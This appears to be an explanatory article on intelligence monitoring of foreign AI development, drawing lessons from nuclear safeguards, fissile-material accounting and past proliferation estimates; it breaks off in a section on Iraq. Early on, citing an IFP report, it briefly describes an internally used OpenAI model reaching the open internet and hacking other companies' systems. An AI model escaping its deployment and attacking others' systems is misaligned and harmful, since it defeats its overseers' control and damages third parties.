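# How governments monitor foreign AI development, and what nuclear proliferation monitoring can teach them

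## What does it mean to monitor another country's AI development?

Monitoring foreign AI development means trying to find out what AI systems other countries are building, how capable those systems are, and what their owners intend to do with them. Private companies build most of these systems, and the leading ones are in the United States and China, so governments spend much of their monitoring effort on firms rather than on arsenals or military laboratories. Their main interest is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and dangerous uses. For example, a model that helps engineers find and repair software flaws can also help an attacker find them.

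Governments have watched one another's nuclear programmes since the 1940s, and many proposals for AI take that experience as their model.

### What an intelligence service tries to establish

An intelligence service that studies a foreign programme wants to know whether the programme exists, how large it is, what it can do, what the people in charge intend, and when it will reach a critical stage. The existence of an AI programme is seldom in doubt when a company advertises its products, but a government may hide a state-backed project. The programme's size depends on its chips, electricity and staff. Its capability is harder to judge, since a model's makers often learn what it can do only by testing it. The encyclopedia entry *Intelligence and Counterintelligence* describes how specialists in scientific and technical intelligence approach the same problem with weapons by inferring capability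 from a country's scientific achievements, industrial base, and research and development programmes.

Intent is the hardest to establish, because photographs can't show it and leaders may not have decided what to do. Knowing a country's intent is also a less complete guide to the danger in AI than in nuclear weapons. A 2026 report by IFP, a Washington think tank, describes how a model that the American company OpenAI was using internally reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. A foreign laboratory could have a similar accident without any hostile plan.

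Intelligence work separates gathering information (collection) from judging what it means (assessment). *How the IC Works*, the U.S. Intelligence Community's public guide to its 18 organisations, describes a cycle of planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Collection produces raw intelligence, which analysts turn into finished intelligence by examining it, adding context and drawing conclusions. For example, a satellite picture of a large new building with rows of cooling units is raw intelligence, which an analyst might use to make the assessment that the building probably houses chips for training AI models.

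*ICD 203*, a directive for American intelligence analysts, requires them to distinguish how likely they think something is from how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. An analyst might think it likely that a laboratory has begun a large training run, yet have low confidence because the only evidence comes from one informant. Where appropriate, analysts should also name indicators, which are observable events that would make the judgement more or less certain. They must also keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions, according to *Objectivity*, a summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies.

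These rules exist because good collection does not guarantee good assessment. Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan for the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel at least a year beforehand. Months before the attack, an analyst reported that a day-long Hamas exercise matched the plan, and an Israeli unit tasked with challenging prevailing views issued four warnings. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that collection worked but interpretation failed, because officials read new information as support for what they already believed. The official American inquiry into prewar intelligence on Iraq's weapons also put much of the blame on analysis, although RAND, a research organisation, adds that gaps in collection and the reliability of sources were at issue too.

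Monitoring AI probably relies more on assessment than monitoring most military subjects does. Analysts can learn a good deal about a missile from a picture of it on its launcher, but they can learn little about AI models from a picture of the data centre that houses them.

### Kinds of intelligence

Human intelligence is information from people. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* points out that overt collectors such as military attachés collect most of it, although the public associates it with spies. An engineer is a human source if she tells a foreign official that her laboratory has started an unannounced training run.

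Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and computer networks. In AI, it could mean messages between a laboratory's executives, or internal test results that an agency copies from its servers. Human and signals intelligence are the most direct ways to learn about plans and unpublished results. IFP recommends that American agencies reorganise their work on Chinese technology, and it lists laboratory executives, research leads and laboratory IT systems among the targets.

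Imagery intelligence consists of visible-light, infrared or radar images, mostly taken from overhead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that satellites could spot specialised cooling equipment, and that infrared sensors could detect the heat of a large computing site even if the building is hidden.

Open-source intelligence uses what anyone can read or buy, such as research papers, job advertisements, company accounts and commercial satellite pictures. Analysts can also test some AI systems directly, which they cannot do with nuclear weapons, because some developers publish open-weight models that anyone can download and run. Open sources can even expose things a state wants to keep secret. The investigative group Bellingcat used leaked telephone metadata and flight records to identify the Russian agents who had shadowed the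 opposition politician Alexei Navalny before his poisoning in 2020. CSIS nevertheless holds that open sources cannot fully replace secret collection, because the managers of a covert AI project, for example, would publish no papers and release no models.

Trade and financial records fall into several of these categories, since some are public and others come from informants or government files. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a sudden rise in a region's imports of AI chips, far beyond what its known data centres need. One such record proves little on its own, so analysts would want to know whether the power supply, construction and hiring in the region are also consistent with an undisclosed data centre.

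### Monitoring and verification

An intelligence service needs no permission for any of this, although doing it may break the other country's laws. Such intelligence monitoring differs from verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement and usually requires some cooperation from that party.

Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, shows how the two overlap in the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia. Each side uses satellites, radar and electronic surveillance to observe the other. Diplomats call these remote sensors national technical means, and both countries would operate them with or without a treaty, because they supply basic intelligence about the other's forces. Inspectors on the ground are another matter: they can enter only because a treaty lets them in. (Wasil and colleagues stretch the term national technical means to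 cover whistleblowers and financial intelligence. The narrower sense, a state's own remote sensors, is the usual one in arms control.)

Verification is also narrower than monitoring. An intelligence service may want to know everything about a new missile, including its accuracy and how crews train with it, but verifying a treaty that only limits the number of missiles requires just a count. Verification still takes judgement, because treaty language can be unclear and the evidence incomplete. Political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity is a violation and whether it matters. Woolf reports that the United States has in the past considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. When a treaty goes to the Senate, the State Department prepares a formal assessment of verification, and the intelligence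 agencies will probably supply a separate assessment of monitoring, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009).

Proposals for verifying limits on AI include inspecting data centres, chip factories and developers, and building chips that transmit data about their location or use. All of these require agreements that governments have not yet made. For now, a state has to rely on intelligence monitoring to learn about a rival's undisclosed AI work.

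Even a good agreement would not remove that reliance, because inspectors need to know where to go. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a system of declarations, measurements and inspections, called safeguards, that checks whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Safeguards work best at facilities that a state has declared, but a government that wants to cheat can build another facility and not declare it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists four countries where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Syria, North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In the first three, the investigation began mainly or entirely with tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers because of the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

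Intelligence agencies also depend on inspectors, because a government can dismiss a foreign agency's documents as forgeries, and sometimes they might be. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that international inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove an allegation, while national agencies are better at finding the first signs of hidden activity. This cooperation is controversial and carries risks for both. IFP expects inspectors and agencies to depend on each other in AI too, because an agreement that covers known data centres is worth little unless each party is confident that the other has no large unreported ones.

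### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model needs specialised chips that carry out very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A few companies design the best ones, and a small number of factories can make them. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres that have enough electricity and cooling, and link them with fast connections so that they work as one machine. IFP notes that a single state-of-the-art server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a system that fills a rack can cost more than $3 million.

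The developer then uses this machine for a training run. The model starts as a huge set of numbers with no useful content. During pre-training, the software makes the model predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text and other data, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. In one important method of post-training, the next stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks, and the software reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The final numbers, called the model weights, are the finished product.

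Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, can be measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Wasil and colleagues put the training compute of the most powerful models of 2024 at roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision typical of training. At 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 10,000 such chips would need about a month to reach 10<sup>25</sup>. The largest training runs have grown since.

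Two developers with the same chips may still produce very different models. Better algorithms, meaning better methods of designing and training models, get more ability out of each operation. Good data also helps, as do experienced researchers who know which experiments are worth the expense. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to transfer some of the stronger model's ability cheaply. IFP lists these among the drivers of progress and wants companies to disclose how much each contributes, since outsiders know little about this.

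An intelligence service can monitor the physical parts of this process more easily than the ideas and files. Chips have to be shipped from a factory, data centres draw power and give off heat, and staff have careers, colleagues and sometimes grievances. An algorithm, however, may fit on a page, and a model's weights are a file. A trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, would fit on a portable drive, and anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid for the training run.

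### What counts as a dangerous capability

Governments worry most about AI capabilities in four areas. One is cyber attack, where models find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. IFP regards Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, as a significant jump in this capability, large enough that the US government restricted its deployment.

The danger that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons is more disputed. Current models can design working viral genomes and answer questions about laboratory problems better than human virologists. This does not show that a novice could make a weapon with their help, and IFP acknowledges that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, though models have improved on every biology benchmark since.

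Military use covers autonomous weapons, planning operations and analyzing intelligence. The worry is often that AI will give a rival's armed forces an advantage, which a model can do without being unsafe in any technical sense.

AI could also automate AI research by writing the code, choosing the experiments and eventually building its own successors. Such a system could bring the other dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them, though it would harm nobody directly. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation could come by 2028. The evidence that partial automation is already speeding up progress is mixed. IFP cites Anthropic's own measurements, which suggest a faster trend with its Mythos models, and those of the independent research group Epoch AI, which showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

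### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear monitoring concentrates on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs. Baker gives two reasons for this focus. Producing the material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. A government that knows how much fissile material a country has, and where, knows a great deal about whether that country can build a bomb.

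In the AI version of this argument, compute takes the place of fissile material. Advanced chips are expensive and hard to make, and a frontier developer needs many of them, housed where there is a large supply of electricity. IFP calls compute a "crucial, observable input" and urges American agencies to track it much as they track fissile material.

The comparison's practical use depends on whether outsiders can track chips, whether the amount of compute predicts what a model can do, and whether warning comes in time. Tracking is difficult because chips emit no telltale radiation and ordinary businesses buy them in large numbers. Physicists know roughly how much highly enriched uranium a bomb requires, but nobody has a comparable figure for the compute behind a dangerous model, and any such figure would keep falling as algorithms improve. Nuclear programmes usually take years, whereas IFP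 estimates that Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months and that AI's cyber capabilities double roughly every five months. If an agency needs a year to confirm its suspicions, its assessment could be accurate but describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

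## How is a secret nuclear weapons programme detected?

Detecting a secret nuclear weapons programme mostly means looking for fissile material and the plants that make it. The IAEA checks the material a state has declared, while national intelligence agencies do most of the searching for undeclared material.

### The route to a bomb

A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, a workable design and some confidence that the device will explode. It can get the material by enriching uranium or making plutonium.

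Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that a weapon needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A conversion plant turns the mined uranium into a compound that becomes a gas when heated, and centrifuges spin the gas to separate the two isotopes, a little at each pass. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines highly enriched uranium as containing 20 per cent or more uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 per cent, but Baker points out that an operator can rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel so that they make weapon-usable uranium.

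Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Inside a reactor, uranium-238 atoms absorb neutrons and decay into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically.

Many of these steps are also part of ordinary nuclear power production, so a state can go a long way towards a bomb with a civilian explanation for everything it builds. But each step leaves signs that outsiders can look for. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), a study for the US government, focuses mainly on undeclared enrichment and undeclared plutonium production.

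Designing the weapon and machining its parts takes fewer people and less space, which makes the work easier to hide. A test explosion is hard to hide, but it comes so late that a government that waited for one would have few options left. The National Academies add that some weapons may not need a test, depending on their design and how much risk the maker accepts. The Defense Science Board's *Assessment of Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Technologies* (2014), written by a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, therefore recommends detecting a programme as early as possible in its planning and acquisition, when there are still many ways to slow or reverse it. But planning and early research look much the same whether their purpose is civilian or military, which is another reason to concentrate on fissile material.

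The IAEA plans its inspections by working out the technically possible routes each state could take to a bomb. A state with reactors might, for example, remove spent fuel from a declared store, separate the plutonium at a declared plant without reporting it, and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden workshop. Inspectors then look for ways to detect each step. This analysis leaves out whether the state wants a bomb, which intelligence agencies have to consider.

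### Accounting for declared material

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, through comprehensive safeguards agreements. In June 2020, 175 states had such agreements, according to the National Academies. Each state tells the IAEA which facilities hold nuclear material, how they are laid out and how much material each one holds. Facility operators keep accounts of this material, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find.

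Inspecting a store full of containers is like a stocktake. Inspectors count the containers, read serial numbers, weigh some of them, hold radiation detectors against them and send small samples to a laboratory. Suppose a state wants to take 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 300 cans. It could empty a few cans, which inspectors would notice by making quick, rough measurements of many cans. Or it could remove about 270 grams from each of 30 cans. Only slower, more sensitive measurements would reveal that, so inspectors make them on a random sample. If 30 of the 300 cans are short, a random sample of 22 has a better than 90 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Baker reports that the IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

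Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the recordings show that nobody has opened the container, inspectors can rely on the previous measurement instead of repeating it. The seals have features that are hard to counterfeit, since a state could otherwise break one and fit a copy. The National Academies note that once an operator has put spent fuel into a storage cask, inspectors can verify the fuel only by checking the seal on the lid.

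The IAEA also installs instruments that work without an inspector present. One, the On-Line Enrichment Monitor, checks enrichment continuously inside a plant, and the IAEA used it in Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement. These instruments save inspectors' time, which matters for an agency whose verification budget was roughly $150 million in 2022.

### How much material matters, and how soon

The IAEA defines how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect using a unit called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It differs from critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, because it allows for material lost in processing. The current values are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched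 to less than 20 per cent, which would need further enrichment.

Critics cited by Baker think these values are two to eight times too high. If they are right, a state could make a bomb with 1 to 4 kg of plutonium, and a system that reliably detected the loss of 8 kg could still miss enough for a weapon.

Inspectors also have to detect a loss in time for governments to react. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal weapon parts:

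| Starting material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other unirradiated compounds | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

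These times are based on the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the state has already built and tested all the necessary workshops and finished every other part of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

According to an earlier edition of the glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time available for detection should roughly match the conversion time. In practice, inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Even monthly visits are too infrequent to match the table's conversion time for plutonium metal. A state that removed some the day after an inspection could have its weapon parts about three weeks before the next one. Cameras and surprise visits reduce that risk. Critics also consider the longer intervals out of date, because modern centrifuges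 enrich uranium much faster than the equipment available when the IAEA set its goals.

### When the uncertainty is larger than a bomb

Counting works for fuel assemblies and sealed cans, and would work for AI chips, because each one is a separate object. Plants that handle nuclear material as liquid, gas or powder have to measure it instead. The IAEA then compares the amount that should be there with the amount that the operator finds, and calls the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF:

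MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg, it should have 600 kg left. If the operator then measures 594 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg. The missing plutonium may be stuck in pipes or lost in waste, the measurements may be slightly wrong, or somebody may have taken it. Inspectors expect some MUF every year in a plant like this, whereas any difference in a store of countable items needs an explanation. The plant's MUF will sometimes be negative, which means the operator measured more plutonium than the records show.

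They therefore need to know how large an innocent difference could be. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent (one standard deviation). If the errors follow a bell curve, the measured difference will fall within one standard deviation of the true difference about two-thirds of the time. The 1 per cent figure dates from the 1970s and describes what a plant should achieve in normal operation.

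Suppose a large plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and draws up its balance once a year. One per cent of 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors raised an alarm whenever more than 8 kg seemed to be missing, they would accuse an honest operator in about 46 years out of 100. To reduce false alarms to one year in 20, they would have to tolerate an apparent loss of up to about 132 kg. But then a state that took 8 kg would set off the alarm only about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a state that took nothing. A state would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure, before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing from the annual balance alone.

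A state could deliberately hide diverted material within this margin of expected measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" and lists it among the concealment methods that inspectors must consider. Others include falsifying records, borrowing material from another facility during an inspection, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

Inspectors can respond by checking the balance more often. In an idealised monthly balance, the same plant would handle about 667 kg, and 1 per cent of that is less than 7 kg. At the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of catching the removal of 8 kg in a single month, up from 6 per cent. A full inventory disrupts production, so inspectors also make partial checks between the main ones.

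More frequent balances help less if someone steals two-thirds of a kilogram each month. To detect this, inspectors add up the differences over many months. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel, and the uncertainty over a year falls to about 23 kg. But if an instrument always reads slightly high, the errors don't cancel and the uncertainty returns to 80 kg. Inspectors therefore check the operator's measuring system as well as the plutonium. They watch the staff calibrate instruments, ask them to measure standards whose true value the IAEA knows, and send samples to an independent laboratory. They also compare what one plant reports sending with what the next reports receiving.

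The remaining defence is to watch the ways out of the plant. Inspectors check its layout during and after construction for unreported pipes or rooms. Cameras, seals and radiation monitors cover the routes by which plutonium could leave. Someone removing 8 kg of plutonium would have to get past these measures even if the annual accounts were too imprecise to show the loss. The measures make cheating much riskier, but they don't produce a figure that makes up for the uncertainty in the accounts. The IAEA can therefore be much more confident that nothing is missing from a store of sealed cans than from a large reprocessing plant.

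When something looks wrong, inspectors first ask the state to explain it. They may then repeat the measurements, if necessary with part of the plant shut down, or ask for access beyond their normal rights. The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council without proving that the state diverted nuclear material, because the formal test is whether the agency can verify that the material is still in peaceful use. Baker finds that in practice the agency reserves this step for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

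### Finding sites that a state has not declared

Even careful measurements of declared plutonium reveal little about an undeclared centrifuge plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, it became clear that Iraq had run an undeclared weapons programme while under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA responded with reforms that led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Accepting such an agreement is voluntary, and more than 135 states had signed one by 2020.

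A state with an Additional Protocol must report on activities that involve little or no nuclear material but would support a weapons programme, including uranium mining, centrifuge manufacturing, certain kinds of research, and the use of other buildings on a nuclear site. These reports give inspectors more to cross-check. If a state's mines produce more uranium than its declared plants receive, inspectors will want to know where the rest went. If they find a centrifuge workshop that the state should have reported, the omission is a warning sign, because there is seldom a peaceful reason to hide one.

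Inspectors can visit the declared places, usually at 24 hours' notice. They can also request access to almost any other location in the country, but there they must first take environmental samples, and may look around with other instruments only if the samples do not settle the matter. A state that says it cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way, for example at a neighbouring site, which leaves room for argument and delay.

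Even so, the protocol can eventually allow the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities, which includes finding no sign of hidden facilities. The agency first reached this conclusion in 1999. It doesn't do so for states with only a comprehensive agreement, because it has too little power to investigate there.

The IAEA adopted environmental sampling in the 1990s. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and sends the cloth to a specialised laboratory, which looks for the tiny particles that processing uranium or plutonium leaves behind. One technique the IAEA describes can analyse picograms (trillionths of a gram) of material. Particles enriched to 60 per cent would be hard to reconcile with an operator's claim that a plant has never enriched uranium beyond 5 per cent. Removing every such particle from a building is likely to be difficult. However,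 a particle does not directly show when or where it was made, and the IAEA has asked researchers for better ways to determine the age of samples and to trace their origin through impurities.

Sampling works only once inspectors know where to sample. Radiation detectors are little use for searching a whole country because their range is short and natural background radiation interferes, so searchers have to rely on less direct signs. Satellite pictures may show a large building with unusual security, a new power line or earthworks that suggest an underground hall. These features also have innocent explanations, and the pictures do not show whether there are centrifuges inside.

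Few countries can make everything a nuclear programme needs, so agencies also watch for purchases that don't fit the buyer's stated purpose. They learn about these purchases from informants, intercepted shipments and other governments. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that its atomic energy agency had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the purpose listed in the shipping documents was acid filtration. Baker uses this example to show that making governments explain themselves is useful even when they may lie, because inspectors can compare a detailed explanation with other records.

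The Defense Science Board proposed combining such signs in stages. Analysts would use open sources and existing intelligence to pick out suspicious places, companies, people and payments. They would learn the normal pattern of activity around each, then direct scarce satellites and other means of collection at anything unusual. The results would guide the next round of searching. Armed forces already used similar methods to track insurgents, but the Board found that those monitoring nuclear programmes had not yet taken advantage of them.

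Governments had designed the existing tools to check agreed numbers at agreed places, and the Board judged them inadequate for finding a small or new programme, perhaps one with a single significant quantity of material. It also expected states to get better at deception as they learned how much outsiders could see. The assessment dates from 2014, and the Board had reason to stress the gaps because it was arguing for new investment. But small programmes are still harder to find, because a plant that makes material for one bomb a year needs less equipment and electricity than one that makes material for 20.

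### Listening for nuclear tests

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth, much as an earthquake does. An international organisation, the CTBTO, has spent more than two decades building a network of about 300 sensor stations to detect nuclear explosions. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, some detect sound waves in the oceans or the atmosphere, and others sample the air for radioactive traces. Because waves reach different stations at different times, analysts can work out where they came from. Radioactive traces can help show that an explosion was nuclear.

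The network belongs to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The sensors still operate, and member states receive both the raw data and the analysis. The treaty would also allow inspectors to visit the site of a suspected test, but only once it enters into force.

Several governments also run their own sensors. The main American agency for research on nuclear monitoring allotted about $170 million to satellite-based detection of nuclear explosions in 2020, nearly a third of its monitoring and verification budget, according to figures in the National Academies study. The Defense Science Board described the US Air Force's long-standing detection system as seriously in need of modernisation.

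A state may try to keep a test too small to detect, or skip testing altogether. Test detection is therefore a good way to catch a state that breaks a test ban, but it gives poor early warning of a first bomb.

### Tips from national intelligence agencies

The IAEA has no spies and no general power to search a country. It studies trade data, published research and satellite images, but Baker finds no evidence that it has a comprehensive method for finding undeclared sites. He concludes from expert opinion and past cases that tips from national agencies appear to be irreplaceable. No treaty requires governments to provide these tips, and they do so informally and not always consistently.

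When the IAEA receives a tip, it has to build its own evidence. It can compare the allegation with the state's declarations, purchases and earlier inspection results. It can also ask the state for an explanation and, under an Additional Protocol, request access and take samples. Baker compares this to screening many people for a disease with a cheap test, then giving the doubtful cases a more expensive and reliable one. Without an Additional Protocol, the second stage, inspection, is very weak, so a tip may achieve little. If inspectors confirm a tip, the government that gave it also benefits, because the finding can support UN penalties.

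The objection to relying on tips is that it makes the IAEA, a neutral body, depend on governments that are not neutral. An intelligence agency may pass on forged documents, knowingly or not. It may also withhold what it knows about a friendly country and share everything about an enemy, so that inspectors spend their time on the countries that well-informed governments dislike. The accused state may be unable to answer properly if the intelligence agency, to protect a source, will not let the IAEA show it the evidence. The more closely inspectors work with intelligence services, the easier it is for a state to call them spies and keep them out.

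Forgery is a more serious risk when inspectors can't check a tip by taking samples. If an agency claims that a particular building contains a centrifuge plant, inspectors can go there and sample it. Any particles of highly enriched uranium they found would be evidence regardless of who supplied the tip. An allegation about weapon design may rest on documents and computer files, with no nuclear material to sample. Inspectors then have to judge whether the files are genuine, partly by considering the reputation of the government that supplied them.

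Sampling does not stop governments from choosing which intelligence to share with the IAEA. The agency's routine work is partly protected because it plans inspections around six published factors, such as a state's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. It also uses tips from several governments when it can get them, but it cannot know what any of them has left out. Refusing tips would make the agency look more independent but leave it little chance of finding a well-hidden plant.

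The Defense Science Board wanted to go further and blur the boundary between cooperative and unilateral monitoring. That makes sense for an American analyst, because trade records, satellite pictures and inspection reports are more useful together. But it would give a state deciding whether to admit inspectors more reason to suspect that whatever it shows them will end up with a foreign intelligence service.

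## How often has intelligence on nuclear and biological programmes been right?

American and British agencies have usually judged correctly whether a country was trying to build nuclear weapons, at least in the decades that historians can check. They have been worse at predicting when a programme would produce a bomb, sometimes expecting it too early and sometimes too late. The systematic studies of these judgements do not cover biological weapons. The largest known biological weapons programme stayed mostly hidden for about 15 years.

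### Scoring the estimates

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often intelligence is wrong, because legislators and journalists investigate surprises but rarely correct forecasts. Abbot Smith, a senior estimator at the CIA, once tried to count the right and wrong judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, the agreed assessments of the American agencies, and found it impossible. Decades later, *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (Friedman, 2014) quoted a scholar as saying that "no one knows" how good the estimates are overall.

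Miller (2021) asked a narrower question, how often American estimates from 1957 to 1966 were right about whether a foreign country was seeking nuclear weapons or would do so. He found 199 statements that were definite enough to check, and left out another 54 that relied on words such as "could" or "might". He counted a statement as correct if it gave odds above 50 per cent and the event happened, or odds below 50 per cent and it didn't. Close to 80 per cent were correct overall, but accuracy changed a lot over the period. The figures below come from the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* or are calculated from it.

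| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable statements | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
| Wrongly predicted a weapons effort | 18 | 8 |
| Missed a weapons effort | 4 | 13 |
| Score of someone who always answered "no" | 58% | 64% |

In the late 1950s, the analysts would have done better by predicting that no country would seek the bomb. They were also far too confident when they predicted a weapons effort. They treated one as certain in 14 statements from those years, and only 6 of those were right. In the 1960s, 29 of 31 such statements were right.

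Miller attributes the improvement to the agencies learning from their early failures. In 1958 they chose certain countries as targets for better intelligence. Allowing for differences between the countries, accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for these targets and about 14 points for the others. The first reconnaissance satellites began work in 1959, but they mostly photographed countries other than those where the estimates improved. The improvement came in countries such as Canada, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany, most of which were American allies with open political systems. Success there does not prove that an agency could judge the intentions of a secretive rival, although 13 of the 15 statements about China were also correct.

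Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount found a much worse record in *Misestimation* (2014), which studied 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. An earlier version of the paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), reports that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. *Weapons grade*, Koch's article about Montgomery's research, puts the number of overestimates at 9 of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. The researchers believe the main cause was policy, because estimates of a country's programme tended to grow when a government had already decided to treat that country as a threat.

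Alexander Bollfrass, who compared American, British and German records from the Cold War, found nearly the opposite. In an article for Good Authority, he calculated that American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong half the time. He found that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

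Much of this disagreement probably comes from what the researchers counted. Montgomery and Mount looked only at states thought to have tried for a bomb, so their sample excludes every correct judgement that a country was not trying. They also gave each programme a single verdict, although an agency may have written dozens of estimates about it, some good and some bad. Miller and Bollfrass scored each estimate separately. Their percentages are higher partly because agencies write many undramatic estimates, and a correct statement that Japan is not building a bomb counts as much as a missed weapons programme.

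Some judgements about whether intelligence was right may also change. By 2010, Montgomery doubted American claims that North Korea had a uranium enrichment programme. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern centrifuge hall, which his hosts said contained 2,000 machines.

These studies therefore don't yield a single error rate that a government could apply to its next estimate, but they do show which judgements deserve more trust. Bollfrass's later and more detailed study, *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021), follows what American, British and West German analysts wrote about India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. The analysts usually described a country's current facilities accurately but had far more trouble judging what its government intended to do next. Collecting more information about intentions did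 not reliably help. Clear overestimates were a minority.

West Germany also had an advantage over services with better means of collecting intelligence. Its companies sold nuclear technology to Argentina and its scientists worked there, which gave it a good understanding of what the Argentines could do.

### The first Soviet bomb

In 1948, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union might conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950 but would most probably have one by mid-1953. They also admitted that they could not determine the Soviet project's exact status (*Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, Atomic Archive). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949 (*The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, Wilson Center), almost four years before the date the analysts had thought most probable and several months before the earliest date they had thought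 possible.

American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the explosion within days. But the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates repeated the mid-1953 date in a paper produced three weeks after the test and three days before President Truman announced it (National Security Archive). The office's analysts were so cut off from scientific intelligence that they did not know the test had happened. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes an office that had isolated itself from almost the whole defence and foreign policy establishment.

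Other Americans had guessed even later dates. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years (Houghton, 2014, *(W)Archives*). Houghton blames a habit of underrating Soviet industry. The analysts also did not know how much Soviet spies inside the American project had helped. American intelligence on Nazi Germany's bomb project had been good, and Houghton attributes the difference to organisation in a later book, summarised by Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*. Groves had controlled the whole intelligence effort against Germany, whereas several offices shared the Soviet problem.

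Organisation may explain why analysts missed evidence, but it doesn't fully explain why they set the earliest possible date so late when they knew so little. That looks more like ordinary overconfidence, which is still common. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) tested nearly 2,000 national security officials on more than 60,000 judgements and found them overwhelmingly too sure of their answers.

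### Iraq, underestimated and then overestimated

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb but missed most of its work on one. Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. Few analysts expected anyone to revive it. Inspectors found the equipment after Iraq's defeat.

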